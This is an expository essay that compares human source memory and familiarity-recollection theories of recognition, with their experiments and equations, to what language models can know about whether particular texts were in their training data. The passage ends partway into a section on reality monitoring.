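# Source memory and the familiarity-recollection distinction as models of what language models can know about their training data

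## What a claim to have read something rests on

Source memory is memory of where, when, how or from whom a person learned something. Psychologists study it separately from memory for the thing learned, because people often remember a story in detail but forget whether they read it, saw the film or heard it from a friend. The same gap may exist in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous collections of text, and users sometimes ask them whether a particular book or article was included. Psychology has well-developed theories of how people answer such questions about their own past, but it is not obvious how much of this work applies to language models.

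Suppose someone asks a woman whether she has read *Moby-Dick*, and she says yes. Her answer could rest on any of four grounds. She may remember a particular occasion of reading it, such as a week in a rented cottage. She may remember no occasion but find the pages familiar when she opens the book. She may know what is in it (the ship, the captain, the whale) and take that as sufficient. Or she may infer that she read it because she has a degree in American literature and the novel was on the syllabus. The last two grounds can mislead her even if nothing is wrong with her memory, since many people who have never opened the book know about the whale, and many students skip assigned reading.

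A language model asked the same question might also say yes. It can certainly describe the plot, and it can reason that any very large collection of English text is likely to include a famous novel long out of copyright. Either its knowledge of the contents or that inference would produce a fluent "yes". It is much less clear whether a model has anything like the woman's sense of familiarity or her memory of the week in the cottage.

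People can often say what their claim to remember something rests on. Kihlstrom (2020), in *Varieties of recollective experience*, had students study lists of words and later say which words they recognised and on what basis: remembering the moment of study, just knowing that the word was on the list, or feeling that it rang a bell. A student taking a multiple-choice exam may likewise remember the lecture, know the answer, or pick whatever looks familiar. "Knowing" in these experiments means knowing a fact about one's own past, that a word was on the list, whereas knowing what a book contains is knowing a fact about the book. Kihlstrom also allows for beliefs about the past that people infer from other information. Malvina Dean, the last living survivor of the *Titanic*, is an extreme case of knowing without remembering, since she was two months old when the ship sank.

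### Recognising, recalling and remembering where

Recognition is judging that one has met something before when it is present again, as when one spots a former neighbour in a crowd. Recall is producing something from memory when it is absent, as when one comes up with the neighbour's name at home the next day. Mandler (1980), in *Recognizing*, restricts recognition to judging that an event has occurred before, which need not include knowing what the event is. In Mandler's example, a passenger on a bus is sure of having seen a man before but cannot say where, and runs through the possibilities until realising that the man is the butcher from the supermarket.

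The example involves two processes. Familiarity is a graded signal that one has met an item before, without any detail of the occasion. Recollection is the retrieval of such details, like the shop counter, the Saturday queue and what the man said about the lamb. (Mandler called the second process retrieval, and included in it working out who the man is as well as remembering a meeting with him.) Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell, in *Recognition Memory*, caution against confusing the technical sense of familiarity with the everyday one. Any dog is familiar in the everyday sense, because we know what dogs are, but familiarity in the technical sense means having met this particular dog. This distinction is important for language models. A routine legal notice may look familiar to a model in the everyday sense because the training data held thousands like it, whether or not it held this one.

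Memories also differ in content. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, including their time, place and circumstances, such as one's first day in a new job. Semantic memory is general knowledge held without remembering when one learned it, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the distinction in 1972, and Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* traces how the definitions changed. In Tulving's original account, semantic memory holds no record of how its contents got there. He later observed that a person can sometimes use one system to answer a question meant for the other. The woman who says she has read *Moby-Dick* because she knows the plot is using general knowledge to answer a question about an event in her life.

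Repetition seems to make memories less episodic and more semantic. In one of Kihlstrom's experiments, 44 students studied the same 20 words fifteen times within about ninety minutes, with a recognition test after each round. In the first test they said they remembered studying 55% of the words and just knew that another 15% were on the list. By the fifteenth test the figures were 33% and 64%. Recognition was by then almost perfect, but the separate occasions had become harder to tell apart. So a person may be very sure of having met something but unable to recall any particular occasion, because there were so many.

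Source memory lets someone say that a restaurant tip came from her sister and not from a magazine. People can recollect the source directly, but they often infer it from whatever they do remember.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

To measure recognition, an experimenter shows people a list of items, waits, and then shows them the same items mixed with new ones, called lures. Saying "yes, I studied this" to a studied item is a hit, and saying it to a lure is a false alarm. The experimenter needs to count both because someone who says yes to everything would score a hit on every studied item.

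Familiarity comes in degrees, so a person needs a criterion, a level above which to say yes. The criterion can change while memory stays the same. In another of Kihlstrom's experiments, students made up rhymes for some of the words they studied and gave free associations to the others. Under a strict criterion, they recognised 69% of the rhymed words and 77% of the others, and also said yes to 26% of the lures. Under a looser criterion, these figures rose to 84%, 88% and 50%. The students were no better at telling studied words from lures, and if anything slightly worse. Most of the extra yeses went to words that only felt familiar, while reports of remembering hardly changed.

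This is why a hit rate alone is weak evidence of memory. Yonelinas and colleagues imagine two groups, one with 78% hits and 35% false alarms, the other with 60% and 10%. These four numbers aren't enough to determine whether the first group has better memory or just says yes more readily. Separating the two possibilities requires measurements at several criteria for saying yes, and some equations. Showing an old item beside a new one and asking which is old removes the need for a criterion, but Yonelinas and colleagues think this hides too much about the underlying processes.

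The same reasoning applies to a model. A text in a model's training data is a member; any other text is a non-member and can serve as a lure. A model that claims to have read *Moby-Dick*, *Middlemarch* and every other classic a user names may be right each time without showing that it remembers any of them. A better test would mix members with non-members that seem equally likely to be in the training data, given the information available to the model.

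### Training, weights and the context window

A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guess is close to random. The training procedure compares the guess with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns (often billions of them), to make that token a little more probable. The procedure then repeats with the next piece of text.

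A model may be trained on a given copy of a text only once. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives figures for Olmo 2, a family of models with public training data. The two smallest models passed once through a mix of 4 trillion tokens, and the largest passed through it about one and a half times. A text with many copies on the web will appear more often.

After training, a model consists of weights and has no separate store of documents. Some texts clearly leave enough in the weights for a model to recite them. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long, nearly word-for-word passages of books from commercial models, and in a few cases entire books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI says its models keep no copies of the sentences they process, but its comparison of them to a teacher who can explain ideas without reciting the books goes too far. Reciting a text shows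 that a model can recall its words, but not whether the weights keep anything about the occasion of training on it.

This first phase, pretraining, produces a predictor of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant in a second phase, post-training, which begins with example dialogues. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives a figure of about 0.6 billion tokens for the dialogues, against 4 trillion for pretraining. Despite their small size, the dialogues have a large effect on a model's statements about itself. Šekrst searched the training data of two model families for the stock phrases chatbots use to deny being conscious, and found them almost absent from the pretraining text but frequent in the example dialogues. The response "Yes, I've read it" may well come from example dialogues too.

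A model can also get information from its context window, the text it can read directly while it answers. This includes the question, the conversation so far, and any document the user has pasted in. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes it as a working memory, distinct from the training data. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* puts the limit for the company's flagship models at a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. If a user pastes in a chapter and asks "Have you read this?", the model can correctly say yes based on the window alone. Some products also save notes from one conversation and insert them into the next. The model can then read on Thursday what the user told it on Tuesday, and report it as if it remembered the conversation.

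Researchers have begun to test models on source questions of this kind. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify who had supplied a word earlier in the conversation, the model or the experimenter. Such tests do not cover the harder case of text that appeared only in a model's training data.

### Three meanings of "source"

Someone who asks a model for the source of a text may want to know who wrote it, which collection or website the training copy came from, or only whether the model trained on the text at all. People seldom need to distinguish these questions about their own reading, since a person who remembers reading a book has usually seen the author's name on the cover. But a model can easily have information that answers one of them without having information that answers the others.

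Authorship is ordinary semantic knowledge. A model can learn from an encyclopedia, a school essay or a bookshop's website that Herman Melville wrote *Moby-Dick*, even if its training data contained no copy of the novel. It may also guess the author from the style of a passage. Neither knowing nor guessing the author is evidence that the training data included the novel.

Where the training copy of a paper came from depends on how developers assembled the data. *OLMo-Detect* lists seven parts of the main training mix for Olmo 2, including web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and two separate collections of academic papers. A physics paper could have come from either collection or from a web page, and its words would be much the same in each case. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes another route for the later Olmo 3, a very large set of academic PDFs that the team converted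 into plain text. Because the developers publish the data, anyone can look up where a paper came from, but a model with only its weights to go on cannot, and next-token training does not require it to learn this.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to link facts to the documents they came from. They built 100,000 short documents from facts about invented people and inserted an identifier into the text of each one during training. Using some of the documents, they then taught the model to give the right identifier along with its answer to a question, and tested it on the rest. It did reasonably well, but it failed on the test documents when the identifier had appeared just once, at the end of a document. The experiment is evidence that weights can link a fact to a document, though here that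 took both a label in the text and practice in citing it. Ordinary web pages sometimes carry a similar label, such as a byline or the name of the site, and a model could learn from that.

Outsiders often have no way to check whether a model was trained on a given text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the company's data in broad classes, such as publicly available data and data from partners. *Extracting books from production language models* notes that companies have not disclosed their exact training collections. It claims only that the passages a model reproduced were in the training data, and extends that claim to a whole book only where the model reproduced the whole book. This caution seems right, since a famous chapter could have reached the model as a quotation on somebody's website.

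Anyone who knows which collection the training copy of a text came from also knows that the text was in the training data. A model is most likely to know who wrote the text, but knowing the author establishes neither fact.

### The hypothesis

Language models may have something like familiarity with their training texts, but little or no recollection of encountering them. If this hypothesis is right, training would leave a graded signal in the weights that is stronger, on average, for texts in the training data than for comparable texts outside it. It would leave little or nothing from which a model could retrieve the circumstances in which it encountered a text, such as the stage of training, the collection the text came from, or the texts that came before and after it.

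Some evidence suggests that models can recognise what they cannot yet recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. They tracked whether each model could produce the right answer, and whether it could accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. The models could tell right answers from wrong ones before they could produce the right answers, and they retained that ability better when training moved on to unrelated material. Davidson and colleagues compare this with human recall and recognition. The parallel is inexact, because a model that confirms a fact is judging a statement to be true, while recognition in Mandler's sense is a judgment that something has occurred before.

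Davidson and colleagues also found that after further training on a changed version of a fact, models gave the new answer to an open question but could still confirm the old answer as well as the new one. It is as if a model found both answers familiar but had no record of when it had learned either. Davidson and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the training text never stated that the old answer was wrong. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

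If a model could reliably name the collection a text came from, without clues in the content or the context window, that would count against the hypothesis's claim about recollection. The claim about familiarity could fail because a signal that researchers can measure in the weights may have no influence on what the model says. Šekrst argues that a model's statement about its own state is evidence of that state only if the two are connected. If a model says it has read *Moby-Dick* because the novel is famous, its answer fails this condition, even if the novel was in the training data and left a trace in the weights.

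The memory terms in the hypothesis refer to functions, so applying them to a model implies nothing about experience. Tulving recounts in *Episodic Memory* that episodic memory was first defined by materials and tasks, and that the definition later came to include the self, subjective time and "autonoetic" consciousness, which is awareness of oneself in the remembered past. The later definition would make the question about models partly one about consciousness. With the functional definition, we only need to ask what information about a past encounter remains and whether the model's answer depends on it.

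## Familiarity and recollection as two grounds for recognition

### From one strength to two processes

In the mid-twentieth century, most psychologists explained recognition by a single quantity, the strength of an item in memory. Studying an item raised its strength, and people judged that they had encountered it before when the strength was high enough. Mandler (2008), in *Familiarity breeds attempts*, recounts that familiarity was then the dominant explanation of recognition, and that the standard view held that only recall required a search of memory.

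An experiment from Mandler's laboratory in 1969 cast doubt on this. People sorted unrelated words into categories of their own choosing and took memory tests at intervals of up to five weeks. Earlier work had shown that people who use more categories recall more of the words, presumably because the categories help them search. If recognition involved no search, the number of categories should not have affected it. But the number of categories accounted for 7% of the variation in recognition scores at first, and eventually for 46%. Mandler proposed that familiarity fades faster than organisation, so people rely more on retrieval as time passes. A later experiment found that organisation affected slow recognition responses but not fast ones.

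Mandler meant the butcher on the bus only as an illustration of familiarity and retrieval. He wrote that recognition with no context is unusual in everyday life and seems to be absent in the laboratory, where the two processes normally work together. *Does the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon require a dual-process explanation?* (Tunney, Mullett and colleagues, 2012) still describes the butcher on the bus as "a rhetorical device or hypothetical phenomenon". So the evidence for two processes has to come from cases where both contribute to the same answer, and researchers need a way to work out how much each contributed.

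### The dual-process equations

Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, proposed what researchers now call the dual-process signal-detection model. Its account of familiarity comes from signal detection theory. Every test item has some familiarity, including the lures, because words vary in how familiar they seem before anyone studies them. The model assumes that the familiarity of new items follows a bell curve, and that studying moves the whole curve upwards without changing its width. People say yes to whatever lies above their criterion. Recollection then adds a second way of reaching a yes:

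false alarms = Φ(−c)

hits = R + (1 − R) Φ(d′ − c)

Here c is the criterion, measured in standard deviations above the average familiarity of a new item. Sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the averages for old and new items in the same units. Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average, so Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(−1) is 0.16. Finally, R is the probability that a person recollects something about studying an old item. The other 1 − R of the old items get a yes only if they are familiar enough, which happens with probability Φ(d′ − c). R does not appear in the first equation because there is no occasion of study to recollect for a new item. (People do sometimes report recollecting one, but the model treats this as negligible.)

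Suppose d′ = 1, c = 1 and R = 0.3. The false alarm rate is Φ(−1), or 0.16. The mean familiarity of old items equals the criterion, so a participant relying on familiarity alone would accept half of them. The hit rate is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65.

If R is zero and the other parameters stay the same, hits fall to 0.50 and false alarms stay at 0.16. This recogniser can still tell old items from new ones well above chance. But it has only a number for each item, with no information about which list the item was on or what else happened at the time. Language models resemble this recogniser if they have familiarity without recollection.

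### What the confidence curve adds

A single hit rate and false alarm rate cannot reveal which kind of recogniser produced them. A recogniser with no recollection but a d′ of 1.39 would also score 0.65 and 0.16 at the same criterion. The two come apart only when the criterion moves:

| Criterion | False alarms | Hits: d′ = 1, R = 0.3 | Hits: d′ = 1.39, R = 0 | Hits: d′ = 1, R = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
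| Strict (c = 2) | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Medium (c = 1) | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Lax (c = 0) | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

A strict criterion excludes many items that are only fairly familiar, but not items that the person recollects. Recollection therefore matters most when people are cautious.

Experimenters get several criteria from one test by asking for confidence ratings, for example on a six-point scale from "sure it was new" to "sure it was old". They first count only the "sure it was old" answers as yeses, then add the next most confident level, and so on, which gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. Familiarity alone gives a smooth curve that is symmetrical about one diagonal of the graph. Adding recollection lifts the left-hand end, where the criterion is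 strict, and makes the curve lopsided. A recogniser that relied on recollection and otherwise guessed would give a nearly straight line.

Researchers usually measure the lopsidedness by converting each rate into standard deviations (z-scores), which makes the curve nearly straight. Familiarity alone gives a slope of 1. In the example with R = 0.3, the slope between the strict and lax criteria is about 0.72. Recognition experiments had found slopes below 1 for decades, often about 0.8, which a familiarity model with equally wide curves cannot produce.

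### Asking people, and setting the processes against each other

Two other methods do not depend on the shape of a curve. In 1985 Tulving introduced the remember/know test, in which people say whether they remember studying an item or just know that they did. *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence* (Yonelinas, 2001) gave this test to 18 students who had studied some words with full attention and others while doing a small task with numbers. They were to answer "remember" only if they could have told the experimenter what they recollected. They answered "remember" for 45% of the words studied with full attention and "know" for 38%. For words studied with divided attention, the figures were 29% and 45%.

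Distraction raised the rate of "know" answers because people can say "know" only about words they do not remember, and distraction left more of those. If the two processes are independent, the rate of "know" answers is (1 − R)F, where F is the probability that an old item is familiar enough for a yes. Dividing 0.38 by 0.55 gives an F of 0.69 for full attention, and dividing 0.45 by 0.71 gives 0.63 for divided attention. So familiarity fell slightly as well, even though "know" answers rose.

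Larry Jacoby's process dissociation procedure, from 1991, relies on what people can do with a memory instead of what they say about it. In the version Yonelinas used, people study two lists of words and then answer questions about one list at a time. For a word from List 1, the question "Was this in List 1?" is an inclusion test, because recollection and familiarity both lead to a yes. "Was this in List 2?" is an exclusion test. Familiarity still leads to a yes, but anyone who recollects seeing the word in List 1 will say no. This gives

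inclusion = R + (1 − R)F

exclusion = (1 − R)F

and subtracting the second from the first leaves R. With R = 0.3 and F = 0.5, people would say yes to 65% of old words in the inclusion test and 35% in the exclusion test. Working backwards, 0.65 − 0.35 gives 0.30, and 0.35 divided by 0.70 gives 0.50. A recogniser with familiarity alone would say yes to 50% in both tests. It could tell that it had met the word, but it would be unable to follow the instruction about lists. (Jacoby's false-fame experiments also set the two processes against each other, using names that people had recently read and could mistake for those of celebrities.)

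In this procedure, R covers only recollection that helps answer the question. Yonelinas gives the example of someone who remembers coughing when a word appeared. That is a detail of the occasion but does not identify the list, so the procedure would count any resulting "yes" as familiarity. The same problem affects any test that asks for one particular detail of the source.

In 2001 Yonelinas compared all three methods and reported nearly identical estimates under standard conditions. The raw scores agree less closely. For words that students had processed for their meaning, simple subtraction gives a recollection rate of 63%, against 54% "remember" answers. For words they had processed for their appearance, the figures are 34% and 19%. Some of this gap arises because students also said yes to new words more often in the inclusion test than in the exclusion test (19% against 11%). All three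 methods showed that processing for meaning greatly improved recollection.

### The list-length experiments

Yonelinas tested the model in 1994 by changing the length of the study lists. Longer lists make recognition worse, and earlier work with Jacoby suggested that they do so mainly by interfering with recollection. If so, the ROC for short lists should be both higher and more lopsided.

Six people, including Yonelinas, took part in the first experiment. Each completed six sessions of about 40 minutes. In every round they saw two lists, one right after the other, at two seconds a word. The lists were the same length, either 10 or 30 words. The tests mixed 10 words from each list with 10 new words, and people answered on a six-point confidence scale.

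| | Short lists | Long lists |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to words from the list in question (inclusion) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Yes to words from the other list (exclusion) | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Yes to new words | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Recollection (R) | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Familiarity (F) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slope predicted by the model | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Slope observed | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The slopes are the most impressive result because Yonelinas calculated R and F from overall yes rates, without using the shape of the curve, and then used them to predict that shape. No one gave a new word the most confident yes, which fits the idea that recollection is rarely wrong.

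List length may also have affected familiarity. F was the same for both lengths, but people said yes to more new words after long lists, so the same F reflects weaker discrimination. Yonelinas allowed for this by subtracting the false alarm rates, which gives 0.41 for short lists and 0.36 for long ones, a small drop compared with the one in recollection. The drop looks bigger in the model's own units, with d′ falling from 1.34 to about 1.08. The safer conclusion is that long lists damaged both processes, and that the slope changed because of the damage to recollection.

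A second experiment used lists of 6 or 18 words and added an ordinary recognition test, in which people judged only whether a word had been in either list. Recollection fell from 0.62 with short lists to 0.39 with long ones. The ROCs from the ordinary test were almost the same as those from the inclusion test, so people seem to use recollection even when a yes-or-no answer does not require it.

In a third experiment, 16 undergraduates studied pairs of words for one second or three. The extra time raised recollection from 0.10 to 0.22 and familiarity from 0.45 to 0.54, but the slope hardly changed (0.79 and 0.80). The model can account for the stable slope because both processes improved together. The slopes predicted from the yes rates were again close to those observed, at 0.86 and 0.81. This comparison tests the model more strictly than the direction of the slope alone, since the model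 allows the slope to change or stay the same.

### Recognition in amnesia

If recollection makes the ROC lopsided, people who have lost recollection should produce symmetrical curves. *Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, Aly and colleagues, 2010) reviews the evidence from patients with amnesia caused by damage to the medial temporal lobes, which include the hippocampus. In a 1998 study, the patients' curves were symmetrical, while healthy people's were lopsided. Healthy people's curves stayed lopsided even when they had less time to study and so scored as low as the patients, so the difference was not simply due to the patients' poorer memory. Several other research groups have since found symmetrical curves in such patients.

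One exception is a group of severely amnesic patients who produced slightly lopsided curves when the study list had only ten words. Yonelinas and colleagues suggest that the patients could recollect two or three words from so short a list. The other exception is a patient whose damage spared the hippocampus but affected the perirhinal cortex next to it. This patient seemed to have lost familiarity but kept recollection, and had the flattened, lopsided curve that the model predicts. This pattern is the opposite of amnesia, so it is hard to describe the two conditions as differences in the strength of a single kind of memory, though the evidence comes from only one patient.

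Researchers disagree more about where in the brain the two processes lie. Yonelinas and colleagues hold that the hippocampus supports recollection and the surrounding cortex supports familiarity. Patients with selective hippocampal damage often fit this pattern, but one group of severely amnesic patients, some of whom had survived heroin overdoses or carbon monoxide poisoning, was impaired in both. Yonelinas and colleagues reply that these patients may also have had damage outside the hippocampus. This is possible, though a critic could fairly object that undetected damage could explain almost any patient who doesn't fit the view. Experiments on rats help because the researchers choose where to make the lesion. In a test of memory for odours, rats with hippocampal lesions lost the lopsided part of the curve but could still recognise the odours by familiarity.

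Evidence from healthy brains separates familiarity and recollection less clearly. In *The neural basis of the butcher-on-the-bus phenomenon*, Yovel reports brain recordings from people recognising faces. The electrical activity was similar for familiarity and recollection, but smaller and briefer for familiarity. One interpretation is that familiarity with a face uses part of the processing that recollection uses.

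### The case for one graded strength

Critics of the dual-process model begin with the remember/know test. Donaldson (1996) argued that people may place two criteria on one scale of memory strength. They would say yes to any item above the first criterion, and call it "remembering" if the item was also above the second. The recogniser with a d′ of 1.39 and no recollection can produce quite realistic figures this way. If its criteria are at 1 and 2, it will "remember" 27% of old items and "know" another 38%, but "remember" only 2% of new ones.

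Defenders of two processes had argued that the data ruled this account out. Dunn (2004), in *Remember-Know*, checked five of their arguments against 72 studies with 400 experimental conditions. According to Wixted and Stretch (2004), in *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, Dunn's analysis showed that detection theory is fully compatible with the findings. Rotello, Macmillan and colleagues (2005), in *The remember response*, concluded that "remember" answers are graded, open to bias and not a pure measure of recollection.

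Familiarity alone can produce lopsided ROCs, so they are not conclusive evidence of recollection either. If people learn some words on a list much better than others, familiarity will vary more among old items than among new ones. If σ is the standard deviation for old items, the hit rate becomes Φ((d′ − c)/σ) and the slope becomes 1/σ, so a σ of 1.25 gives the usual slope of 0.8 without recollection. Psychologists call this the unequal-variance model. In *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007), Wixted accepts that both models describe the curves accurately, but says that studies comparing them directly favour signal detection almost unanimously.

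Wixted and Stretch defend an account in which a person has both recollection and familiarity and bases each decision on the two together. A "remember" response then indicates strong combined evidence, and a "know" response indicates weaker evidence, some of which may be recollection. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* argues that recollection comes in degrees, as familiarity does. If this is right, estimates of R and F from the 1994 model do not separate the two processes, even though both are real.

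A more radical criticism comes from Pratte and Rouder (2012), in *Assessing the Dissociability of Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*. They reasoned that if recollection and familiarity are separate, it should be possible to find one manipulation that mainly affects recollection and another that mainly affects familiarity. If a single strength lies behind both, then plotting the estimates of R against those of d′ should give one rising curve, whatever the manipulation. They also avoided comparing the size of a change in R with the size of a change in d′, because the two are in different units. (The list-length results, where familiarity looks more or less stable depending on the scale, show why this is wise.)

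In Pratte and Rouder's first experiment, 52 students studied 240 words. They typed a related word for some, which should help recollection, and counted the vowels in others. At test, half of the old words appeared in the same colour and case as before, which should help familiarity. In a conventional analysis, matching the appearance improved familiarity (a d′ of 1.24 against 1.07) and had no significant effect on recollection, as dual-process theorists would hope. But conventional analyses treat all words as equally memorable, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. When Pratte and Rouder used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between words, the effect on familiarity became marginal, and the overall pattern fitted a single process.

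Two further experiments gave students between half a second and one second to respond. Familiarity fell as well as recollection, and for the words whose vowels students had counted, the loss was mainly in familiarity. Recollection should have fallen most, because it is supposed to be the slower process. Across all twelve conditions in the three experiments, R ranged from 0.07 to 0.69 and d′ from 0.2 to 1.3, and the two rose together.

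Pratte and Rouder acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The effect of matching appearance was very small, so it was poorly suited to separating the processes. In the speeded experiments, about a third of the students used almost only the ends of the confidence scale, which makes it impossible to estimate R and d′ separately for them. Pratte and Rouder judged by eye that the twelve conditions lie on one curve. Shortening the list mainly raised recollection, as in 1994, though they suspect that the extreme responders distorted the estimate. Their experiments show that the usual evidence for separate processes can disappear under a more careful analysis, but they don't show that the processes are the same.

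### The dual-process reply

Among the replies that defenders of two processes make to the unequal-variance model is one from Yonelinas and colleagues in *Recognition Memory*. More study time raises the ROC without changing its slope, while thinking about a word's meaning raises the curve and lowers the slope, so one number cannot describe recognition. The unequal-variance model has a second number, the spread in memory strength among old items, but it needs an explanation for why that spread changes. Experiments designed to make learning more uneven have not produced the expected effect, so they do not support the obvious explanation, that people learn some items better than others.

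They also object on theoretical grounds that a wide enough spread implies performance below chance. This objection seems weak. With a d′ of 1 and a σ of 1.25, the hit rate falls below the false alarm rate only when the criterion is more than four standard deviations below the mean for new items, and someone with a criterion that low would say yes to almost every item.

Their best evidence comes from a prediction about people who study pairs of words and must then tell intact pairs from rearranged ones. Every word in the test is familiar, so familiarity should be of little use, and the ROC should flatten towards the straight line that recollection produces. The unequal-variance model predicts a curve in this test, as in any other. When Yonelinas ran it in 1997, the ROCs were nearly straight. Yonelinas and colleagues count well over 50 published experiments with similar results, including some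 in which people had to remember whether a man or a woman had spoken a word.

Critics reply that many of these source ROCs are still slightly curved, and that the curvature is evidence of graded recollection. Yonelinas and colleagues answer that familiarity can sometimes help with source questions. In one experiment, people studied the second list five days after the first, so the more familiar words were probably from the second. The ROCs became strongly curved. Familiarity can also help when people learn two items as a single unit. Someone who learns "cloud-lawn" as a compound word, meaning a yard for sky-gazing, can later find the compound itself familiar. Patients with poor recollection did relatively well on pairs they had learned this way.

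They also say that critics have misread the model as claiming that people recollect either everything about an occasion or nothing. It claims that people recollect nothing useful about some items, and that above this threshold recollection can vary in amount. The phrase "all-or-none" in the 1994 paper probably encouraged the misreading. They concede that the threshold can disappear. People who studied 200 photographs of very similar suburban houses, then tried to remember whether each had appeared on the left or the right, produced much more curved ROCs than usual. Yonelinas and colleagues had expected this from a neural model of the hippocampus and the surrounding cortex.

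Wixted's version of signal detection includes recollection, and Yonelinas and colleagues' version lets recollection vary, which narrows the disagreement. They still disagree about whether recollection sometimes fails completely, and whether an ordinary "yes" response comes from one process or from a mixture of both.

### Which claims need two processes

People can recognise something without remembering where they met it. This claim does not assume two processes, since a weak memory might be enough for recognition but not enough to bring back the occasion. Donaldson and Mandler could both accept the claim, and it is enough to explain why a reader finds a paragraph familiar but cannot name the book.

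Answering a question about source requires more than a single memory strength. If two lists are equally familiar, strength alone would lead people to say yes equally often in the inclusion and exclusion tests, but people in the 1994 experiment said yes to 78% of words in the inclusion test and 22% in the exclusion test. They might have used strength as a clue, perhaps by assuming that the most familiar words came from the later list. Yonelinas looked for signs of this in the false alarms and found only small, nonsignificant differences. So people must retain some information about the lists in addition to strength. That information could still be graded, since the two percentages do not show that it has a threshold.

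Other claims do depend on the processes being separable. One is that brain damage can remove recollection and leave familiarity largely intact. The best evidence for this comes from the patients and the rats. Another claim, which the first makes more plausible, is that a system could have excellent familiarity and no recollection, however strong its memories became. But if Pratte and Rouder are right that both reflect a single memory strength, recollection is strong memory, and strengthening a memory should eventually bring back some details of the occasion.

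If familiarity can exist without recollection, a model that saw a text more often could get better at telling texts in its training data from other texts, without ever being able to say where the text came from. If recollection instead comes with strong memory, the texts a model saw most often should be the ones whose origin it can report. Testing this would require texts whose origin the model cannot work out from their content, because the most repeated texts also tend to be the most famous.

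## How people work out where a memory came from

People may remember a detail of an occasion without knowing the source of the memory. Someone who remembers a photograph beside a story about a flood still has to decide whether the story was in a newspaper or on a website. In *Source Monitoring*, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out a theory of these decisions, the source monitoring framework, in which people judge a memory's origin from whatever comes to mind and sometimes get it wrong.

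### Memories without labels

According to the framework, memories usually have no label giving their source, so people infer it. Johnson and Mitchell describe how in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*. Memory keeps some of an event's many features, such as the place, the people, colours, tastes, emotions and whatever one was thinking at the time, and a few or many of these may come back later. People compare what comes back with what they expect from different kinds of memory. If a woman remembers her brother's voice giving her some news, but not his face or clothes, she will probably conclude that he phoned. If she remembers nothing about who told her, or when, she may decide that she simply knows the news or worked it out herself.

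These expectations are only right on average. Some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so a person who relies on vividness will occasionally mistake a dream for something that happened. Johnson and Mitchell consider it a basic tenet of the framework that the same mechanisms produce both correct and mistaken attributions. Mistakes are more common when two sources are similar, or when people were too distracted during the event to connect its details together.

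According to the framework, people can recognise an item from fairly undifferentiated information but need more complete information to identify its source (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024, *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*).

### The quick route and the deliberate route

Suppose a man wonders whether he has taken his evening pill or only thought about taking it. He recalls a few details, perhaps the cold glass and a bitter taste, and compares them with what he would expect to remember if he had taken it. If the match is good enough, he concludes that he did. This takes only a moment, and he may not notice that he has made a judgment. Johnson and Mitchell call such judgments heuristic, and think that most everyday remembering works this way.

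The deliberate process takes longer. If a double dose would be dangerous, the man may not trust his first impression. He can try to remember more about the evening, count the pills left in the packet, and consider whether he is remembering the bitter taste from yesterday. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but rejects the memory after remembering that Frank was out of town that week. The memory may be as vivid as before, but it conflicts with something else the person knows.

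In *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition of Associative and Conjunction Lures*, Ball, Robison and colleagues (2021) describe two ways of rejecting a lure that feels familiar. In disqualifying monitoring, a person remembers something that rules the lure out. In diagnostic monitoring, a person notices that expected details are missing. For example, she can say she has never ridden an elephant because she would surely remember it. This works only if she is right about how much she would remember.

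How strictly people judge a memory's source depends on their goals and the task. They are more likely to judge deliberately when a mistake would have serious consequences, and they make more errors when they have little time or accept weak evidence. Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, found that people made fewer source errors when they considered the possible sources or evaluated the remembered features more carefully. So a person who gets a source wrong may still have the relevant information in memory but not have used it.

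### Telling what happened from what one imagined

The framework grew out of work on reality monitoring, which Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced in 1981. Experiments in the preceding decades had shown how readily people add to what they remember. After hearing "thread", "haystack" and "sharp", people may remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it at the time. After hearing that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher, they often remember hearing that he broke it. Johnson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that this view of memory troubled her, and that she wondered what keeps people from sliding into fabrication if they construct so much of what they remember.

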